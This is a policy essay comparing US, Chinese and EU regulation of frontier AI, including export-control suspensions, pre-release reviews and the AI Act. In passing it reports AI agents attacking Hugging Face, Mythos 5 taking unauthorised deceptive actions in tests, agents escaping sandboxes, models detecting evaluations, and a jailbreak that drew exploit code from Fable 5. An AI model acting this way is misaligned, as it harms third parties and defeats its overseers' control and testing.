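1. Officials develop a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that is working on a new model can ask the government whether the model meets that standard.
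3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, under conditions that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

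Trump also ordered a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The review therefore serves more to help defenders prepare for a model than to determine whether it is safe to release. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology, or hard to control, without meeting the standard. Trump did not specify what happens if officials find a serious problem. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

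The administration settled the details at a White House meeting on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and decided not to publish them. Most of what is publicly known comes from people familiar with the discussions. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but one of these people said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies submit a version close to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where even the company's employees have limited access.

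Restricting employees seems intended to address the use of unreleased models inside laboratories, which many earlier proposals neglected. But the restriction comes late, because a company may use a model internally for months before a version is ready to launch. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an internal research model. The framework also appears to omit open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

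Curi reports that the Commerce Department runs the reviews and has reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra "productive". But according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a review has ever changed or delayed a model.

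### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

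Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, but gave no details of the government's concern. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

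Legally, this was a licence requirement. The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. A commentator in Lawfare, a legal publication, thought the government had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

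An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, disputes this. A person who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or source code, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible. But the rules do not treat handing over ordinary compiled software as a release of its source code, even though people can reconstruct that code with effort. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, although the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

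The department began easing its controls on 26 June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that safeguards were sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick said on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

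The government and Anthropic agree on this sequence of events but disagree about the danger. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated in an open letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them.

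The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on the particular flaw. There was more evidence for the wider worry. Nolan reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 17 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests, including deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off some safeguards, so these results are weak evidence of how Fable behaved in public use.

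Lutnick ended the suspension in exchange for Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. DW reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

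This affects how voluntary the June procedure really is. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. He also confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter to Anthropic. Rep. Liccardo, a California Democrat, had written to Lutnick on 18 June that this new use of export controls raised questions for the whole American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Nolan's article.

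The administration had already used such power against Anthropic in March 2026, when the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Although the administration generally opposes regulation, it has intervened in one frontier developer's business more forcefully than European regulators have so far.

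### The Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six leading AI companies. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Accord as a single page with four layers of safeguards:

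- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking or otherwise gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal checking team.** Employees make sure that the controls and the monitoring work, and fix what does not.
- **An external auditor.** An independent firm assesses whether the controls and the monitoring operate properly.
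- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and oversee the company's response.

Banks and listed companies use much the same arrangement for their finances. It gives a company's leaders more than one way to learn about problems. An engineer who finds that agents have escaped a sandbox may face pressure to keep quiet before a launch, but it is harder to pressure an auditor who reports to independent directors.

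The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Kupor and other officials argue that audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law. If a company tells investors that its models are under control after an auditor has told the board otherwise, the investors may have grounds to sue. The risk of a lawsuit gives the promises some force. It protects shareholders from being misled, but does little for a hospital or power company that an escaped agent attacks.

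Auditors also need standards to audit against. The companies agreed to meet regularly and set these standards, so for now they will largely decide what good controls are. Those meetings carry some legal risk, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI development. The signatories accepted that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law, but set no date. Developers that did not sign the Accord have made no commitments under it. The Accord resembles the commitments that Biden obtained from companies in 2023, but gives more detail about who inside a company checks whom.

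### The Super Intelligence Force and the Federal Trade Commission

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Ferguson, Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

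It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others and to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its tasks include considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. The administration's position has so far rested on the assumption that they can. Kupor has suggested that the group might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

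Ferguson's commission has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The investigation relies on existing law, and it could bring out facts about the July incident that would stay private in a voluntary audit. But the commission's power depends on showing that a company deceived or unfairly harmed someone, and it has no general authority to require a safe training process.

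### Do the companies want rules that protect them?

The suspicion of regulatory capture has some basis. A company with billions in revenue can pay for audits, secure facilities and outside evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Rules that assume a developer can withdraw its model put open-weight developers at a disadvantage. The large companies would also benefit from a single federal law. Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology describes a June 2026 blueprint in which OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", where Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. Anthropic lost its best product for 18 days because of one letter, so it has an obvious interest in a predictable procedure.

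The proposals would also restrict the companies considerably. In its statement protesting the suspension, Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it did so under a statute and through a fair and transparent process. It later asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. A company that wanted only to hold back newcomers would be unwise to invite officials to stop its own releases, and Amodei has since accepted that they might stop its training too.

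These costs do not refute the charge, because an established company may accept a burden that keeps others out. Its executives may also be both sincere and self-interested. It seems more useful to look at whom a particular rule would affect. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, a developer's duties depend on its revenue, its resources and what its systems can do. Companies that only use other firms' models have the lightest requirements, so most start-ups would be little affected. A well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier would face real costs, though it would also be building the kind of model that worries people.

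The administration's own system does worse on this test. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) objects that large companies have read the unpublished review framework while most open-source developers have not. Smaller laboratories fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Others think that leaving out open-weight models could help developers who are trying to catch up. The effect is therefore uncertain, and secrecy makes it harder to check.

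Companies can also influence officials' discretionary decisions when there are no rules. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). For a company with access to the president, a single decision may be worth more than a favourable regulation. The danger of regulatory capture is a good reason to publish the rules and exempt small developers, but a weaker reason to have no rules.

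### Dissent in Washington

Congress has resisted the administration most clearly on state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump's December order tried to do part of what the moratorium would have done, this time by executive action, and governors and lawmakers in both parties objected.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have tried to combine a national standard with real duties. Their 269-page draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that they later split the draft up. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July.

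Under the bill, developers of the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. If a developer's work presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend it, including the company's internal use of a model. Lutnick's letter in June had a similar effect on Fable. Unlike the letter, the bill states a legal test in advance. It also covers work inside the laboratory, which an export rule does not.

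Other members want to go further or in other directions. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to keep a way to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in mid-September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the day of the Accord, and that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bill before the election.

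The cabinet is divided too. Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, while Sacks and Michael fear that regulation or a slowdown would reduce competition among frontier companies. Curi expects Clayton to hold the factions together. Kupor denies any "daylight" between the president and his officials on the need to win. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle how much oversight is compatible with winning.

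### After the midterm elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many may have been thinking of electricity prices and land near their homes, so the figure is poor evidence of support for rules on frontier models.

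The new majorities take office in January 2027, and their committees will be able to demand documents and testimony. Democrats plan to examine the administration's decisions on chip exports and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

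Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. These changes bring the bill closer to what Amodei asked for in November. But the narrower preemption removes much of the bill's appeal to Republicans, because developers would still have to follow stricter state laws.

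Any such bill needs either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even united Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Ordinary bills usually need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Restrictions on chip exports have better prospects, because the leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill.

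## The Chinese position: state control at home, development and security together

Since 2023, companies in China have had to satisfy a regulator before offering a generative AI service to the public. American lawmakers are still debating whether developers should need consent before releasing a model. Like Trump, the Chinese government has little desire to slow AI development. Its officials argue that tight control lets the country develop AI quickly while remaining stable.

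### The case for developing and controlling AI together

Xi Jinping set out China's official position in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026). He compared AI to a swift horse that should run both fast and steadily. He argued that the faster the technology advances, the more precisely governments must judge how much to regulate, and the sooner they must have measures ready against loss of control. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control.

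Chinese officials see less of a trade-off between speed and safety than Trump or Amodei does. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote in a commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), that speed and steadiness support each other and that safety requirements are not shackles. This is plausible where an unsafe product would quickly lose customers or cause a scandal, but less so where a company gets ahead by skipping safety work and nothing goes wrong until much later, which is the situation Amodei fears.

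Two senior Chinese experts argued more bluntly for development in early December, according to the South China Morning Post, as relayed by 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026). Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that development came first and that fears alone did not justify restricting it. He would restrict only systems that can change their own goals or exceed the limits their designers set. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, rather than influential people with their own interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety requirements have not prevented innovation.

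Amodei had used aviation in June to argue for compulsory technical tests. The comparison suits both men because aviation authorities can establish with some confidence that an aircraft is safe, but nobody can yet do that for a frontier model. Gao's proposal would also require a regulator to notice that a system had started to change its goals, which is harder now that models have become better at detecting when they are being tested.

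Chinese scholars also defend the form of the country's AI rules, which until now have been short, targeted measures on particular problems such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. In an interview for Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences supported starting with targeted rules because they have dealt with real problems. He said that AI is used so differently from one industry to another that a law covering everything could end up as a set of empty principles, and that court cases and local experiments will show legislators what a general law should contain. Dai Xin of Peking University added that regulators could reuse tools they already had from years of supervising social media, online games and e-commerce.

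Kupor, in Washington, also worries that a fixed law would soon be obsolete, and concludes that the government should be wary of building a regulatory scheme. China addresses the same problem by letting ministries write rules that they can quickly revise.

### How a service reaches the public

The most important of these rules are the Interim Measures of 2023, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with six other agencies. In *外资企业大模型落地中国* (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026), a Chinese law firm explains to foreign companies how to comply. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described the testing in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Together they give roughly this sequence:

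1. The company checks whether the measures apply. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a tool that only a company's own staff use, and lawyers disagree about some services for business customers.
2. It works out who the provider is. A firm that offers a model through a programming interface is a provider, and a car maker that builds the model into its dashboard may be one as well.
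3. The provider runs a set of tests and submits the results to the CAC. It also gives officials accounts and access so that they can try the model themselves. They have not usually asked for the weights.
4. A provider with its own model goes through a procedure called filing. If the product merely calls on a model that another company has filed, a simpler registration with the local cyberspace office is enough.
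5. After launch, the provider of such an application displays the name of the underlying model and its filing or registration number.

Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms, according to *AI needs guardrails, not gatekeepers*, an opinion article in the state-run Global Times. Providers have to verify their users' identities. By April 2026, companies had filed 868 services.

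The procedure has become easier since 2023. Sheehan recalled that companies then held models back for three to six months while officials wrote the measures and processed the first approvals, which were in effect licences. He now considers the system closer to registration. It takes many hours of staff time, but the CAC doesn't normally refuse a release.

It also keeps most foreign models out. If a service based abroad reaches the Chinese public without meeting the rules, the CAC can have it blocked. Foreign companies therefore tend to build on a Chinese model, as Mercedes-Benz did when it based its in-car assistant on one from ByteDance. Siemens instead filed its own model in December 2025.

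The measures leave a large gap for frontier AI because they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model had attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July, the laboratory would not have had to file anything beforehand, although general cybersecurity and computer crime laws would still have applied to it.

### Content and social stability

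In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing has a more immediate fear of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue agents. The testing reflects this, as Sheehan said that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political content and social issues because the CAC is extending its existing internet censorship system to AI.

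The concern with content extends to how soldiers are portrayed. In August 2025, prosecutors in Shanghai found that a company's model would, on request, produce pictures of soldiers smoking, with tattoos or in revealing clothes (Zhong 2026, *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*). Pan Jingui, a law professor in Chongqing, thinks developers in such cases cannot plead that their technology is neutral, because they shape what a model produces when they choose the training data, design the algorithm and filter the output. The same reasoning would apply to a developer whose model helped someone break into a power station.

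Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material with both a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden mark lets investigators trace who generated, altered or spread a fake. According to media reports that Zhong cites, a university team found that users had become almost 40% more likely to question material of unknown origin, and that tracing a false story across borders took 12 hours instead of an average of 72. The tracing time comes from a single case in which the team took part, so it is weak evidence of a general effect. Zhong also found plenty of unlabelled AI material in short videos, illustrated posts and livestreams.

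Separate rules for AI that interacts like a human took effect in July 2026. The National Data Administration has also published a draft that would bar AI companies from generating content that endangers national security or conflicts with "mainstream" values. etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* explains that a company could reduce or avoid liability by showing that it obeyed the law and took reasonable precautions.

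### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Chinese regulators have done much less about the dangers specific to frontier models. The tests companies must file do not cover cyber abilities, according to Sheehan. The CAC can still act without such tests. After a 2026 campaign against faulty AI applications, it made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code. Sheehan expects the agency to add cyber tests to the existing procedure, which would take far less effort than creating a new system.

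The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. This gives agencies a firmer legal basis for future rules, but the AI clause sets no test that a frontier model must pass and no limit on what the model may do.

Technical standards fill in details that Chinese laws leave open. China has led the development of 78 international standards on AI, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*. They cover areas such as data governance, security and smart cities. The market regulator has also worked with other countries on a guideline for generative AI. It covers serious problems other than loss of control, namely deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, in which someone corrupts a model,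 for example through its training data.

In October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some for large models, agents and computing clusters, to the list of technologies whose export China restricts or bans. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* reports that a commerce ministry spokesman said such technologies could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. Like the American controls on Fable, the proposal treats a model as a possible weapon and restricts foreigners' access to it. It leaves out technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

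| Instrument | Status | Content and social stability | Cyber misuse and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and registration | Binding since 2023 | Main purpose | No cyber tests in the filing; CAC can order safeguards in single cases |
| Labelling | Binding since September 2025 | Main purpose | Little effect |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | In force since January 2026 | General legal basis | General basis for monitoring and assessing risk |
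| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance without legal force | Yes | Yes, including loss of control |
| Additions to the export list | Proposed in October 2026 | No | Cyber misuse by foreign actors |

### Official attention to catastrophic risk

Chinese officials first discussed loss of control in any detail in the AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, which a group of Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is advisory, so companies and agencies face no penalty for ignoring it. Version 3.0 followed a year later, two days after Amodei's essay.

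Xi's speech in July 2026 gave the subject much more political weight. He spoke of measures to prevent loss of control, and of risks that arise within AI itself as well as from its use. Such phrases guide what Chinese officials work on. At a session on 16 October, the State Council, China's cabinet, both discussed how to spread AI through the economy and called for stronger risk assessment, Lianhe Zaobao reports.

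On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, announced faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. He linked the need for cooperation to the AI security incidents of 2026. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports him as saying that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone, and that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international emergency. Bloomberg, cited in SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, saw the announcement as an attempt to strike a balance while recognising that AI could escape control or be used in cyberattacks.

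On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay signed Qingyuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI's abilities, much like the recursive self-improvement that worried Amodei.

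According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post cautions that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the phrase 智能爆发 in the looser sense of a "burst" of intelligence. The warnings about divergent goals and human survival are explicit however the phrase is translated, so the dispute over translation matters less.

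The warning takes up one sentence in the essay's long discussion of cross-border dangers, after deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and electricity systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qingyuan wants countries to cooperate first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to build trust from there, but does not ask anyone to slow down. This programme is cautious for a danger that might threaten human survival, and it would leave frontier models until late in the process.

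The Party's theory journal has thus accepted a premise that Trump called a hoax, while the government's policy on the speed of development remains close to his. Gao and Gong argued against a slowdown about two weeks after the essay appeared.

### The missing general law

Critics of the Chinese system often start by noting that China has no general AI law. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which rank below statutes and the State Council's regulations. As a result, according to a lawyer whom Zhong interviewed, a court hearing a copyright dispute can use the measures as evidence of how careful a provider should have been, but it cannot base a finding of infringement directly on them.

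Zhi replies that China should pass a general law once legislators understand the technology, its uses and the effects of existing rules. He adds that the Civil Code, the Criminal Law and the statutes on data and cybersecurity already apply to AI. Zhong describes a similar view among legal scholars, who want neither to pass one huge law in a single step nor to let the technology develop unchecked. They refer to the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to control while its dangers are still unclear, and very hard to control once they are obvious.

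Officials now seem in more of a hurry than this argument implies. In March 2026 the justice minister said that work on AI legislation would speed up, and in May the State Council's plan for the year included a comprehensive law on the "healthy development" of AI. In July the planning agency promised to accelerate the AI Law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Wang's November announcement covered a "foundational, comprehensive" law and more specific laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

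A national law could still take years. In its plan for 2026, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which would review a bill, told the relevant agencies to research and draft legislation but left the timing of a review to depend on circumstances. Meanwhile, cities and provinces are making their own AI laws, which Outlook's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents as a way to explore options for later safety regulation.

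Wang outlined what the new rules might contain. Companies would get transition periods, guidance, and regulatory sandboxes, where they could test products under relaxed rules and official supervision. Developers and operators would have to manage risks more actively and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The government would review the rules regularly and replace outdated ones. The life-cycle standards could close the gap for models that never leave the laboratory if they are binding and begin with training, but Wang did not promise either.

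### Independence, secrecy and diplomacy

The CAC doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi chairs, and is not an independent regulator. A company that disagrees with it has much weaker protection in court than Anthropic had in the United States. Zhi presents Party leadership as a strength and credits it with a coherent set of rules. Sheehan and Kevin Xu, a technology writer who appeared with him on ChinaTalk's podcast, give a more practical defence. Chinese companies know which agency to approach, whereas officials in Washington spent much of 2026 working out who was in charge.

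Their defence is convincing on efficiency, because Chinese leaders can probably restrict a powerful model within days if it worries them. But the public has no comparable protection when the danger comes from the state's own use of AI, or when reporting an accident would embarrass the leadership.

Enforcement is also hard to check from outside. The CAC has run campaigns against products that failed on filing, safety review or labelling. In September 2025 the police reported penalising a training-data company for processing faces and other sensitive biometric data without the required assessment. Most such cases become known because the authorities choose to announce them. Zhong's account of missing labels is more persuasive because it appeared in the prosecutors' own newspaper, which has little reason to exaggerate the failures of Chinese law. Foreigners can look for labels themselves, but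 they cannot see the test results that companies submit. The same is true of American pre-release reviews, so neither government can easily ask the other to trust its system. Wang called for countries to coordinate vulnerability reports and build mutual trust in their AI systems, but did not say how they would check each other's claims.

Some of the Chinese language about safety clearly serves diplomacy. Xi spoke to foreign guests at a conference where he also celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization. In the passage where he called for human control, he also told countries not to stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others. China often makes this complaint about American export controls, though its own proposed export list is hard to reconcile with it.

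Yet the concern is probably more than diplomatic. *Qiushi* is written largely for Party officials, who gain nothing from a show of worry aimed at foreigners. The State Council discussed AI risks at a meeting about the domestic economy, and the order to MiniMax placed a burden on a Chinese company. China has so far imposed such burdens over content and, more recently, malicious code, but not over loss of control specifically.

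### What Chinese companies test

Companies' own testing follows the same priorities. They have a strong reason to test for forbidden content, because they need the CAC to accept their filing, but no comparable reason to test whether a model would deceive its operators or resist shutdown. Some may run such tests anyway, but the filing procedure does not make the results public.

The need for such tests is growing. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI to match humans but do not yet take seriously the idea that AI could far surpass humans. If that is right, they may be pursuing self-improvement without the fear that led Amodei to call for a speed limit.

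The first real test of the system may be a Chinese model that can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted one before the end of 2026, and IAPS, an American think tank, predicted one in February 2027. Sheehan expects officials to imitate Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could fix their systems. Government agencies and critical infrastructure operators would get the Chinese model first, then selected companies, then the public. He acknowledged that the written rules do not require this, since a developer could complete every test in the filing without measuring its model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

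## The European position: binding duties that developers must show they meet

The European Union requires tests for cyberattack skills and loss of control, which China's filing procedure leaves out. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to look for such dangers, reduce them and keep evidence of what they did. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these developers. By early December it had sent formal questions to dozens of companies and was reportedly preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, but had not yet opened either.

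### Safety as a condition of sale

The Commission's position is that anyone may offer a model to Europeans if it meets European safety rules. Regnier, the Commission's technology spokesman, told reporters in September that compliance was an obligation, Politis reports. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that companies' talk of AI wiping out humanity might be partly marketing, but that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Sacks had given American companies similar advice, but the Commission can order a company to withdraw its model.

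The Commission also puts the burden of proof on developers. A developer has the training records, test results and unreleased versions of its model, and an outside authority would need a lot of time and money to learn the same things. EU chemicals law follows the same logic, requiring manufacturers to supply safety data before they may sell a substance.

Like Amodei and Gong Ke, von der Leyen compared AI to aviation. At a G7 lunch in France in June 2026, a few days after the American order that cut off Fable and Mythos, she said that aircraft are tested before they fly and that Europe and the United States could lead the way on AI as they had on flight safety. She wanted independent bodies to evaluate models before release, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The AI Act does not require this. A developer can release a frontier model in Europe without the Commission's approval,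 whereas an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. The developer's burden of proof is to have its evidence ready when the Commission asks for it.

The third part of the case is that law serves innovation better than official discretion. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* quotes Virkkunen as saying the Act "gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest". The unexplained American order to suspend Fable makes this argument more persuasive. By contrast, under Article 91 of the AI Act, even a request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

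The AI Act is vague on two points that became important in 2026, which makes it less predictable for companies. It does not clearly say how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, or how far the duties apply to work inside a laboratory.

### Which models pose systemic risk

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The frontier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because it could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

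No one can tell from a model alone whether it meets this definition, so the Act presumes that any model above the compute threshold does. The developer of such a model must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. Heim and Koessler had recommended a similar approach. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

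The European Commission regards all stages of a model's development as the same model. The duties therefore apply at every stage, and a developer cannot avoid them by treating each version as a new model.

### The four frontier duties

Article 55 sets out what the developer of such a model must do.

The developer must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, so the duty's value depends on the quality of the science behind those methods. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, such as asking the model to break into a practice network or looking for prompts that defeat its safeguards. The developer must also document these tests.

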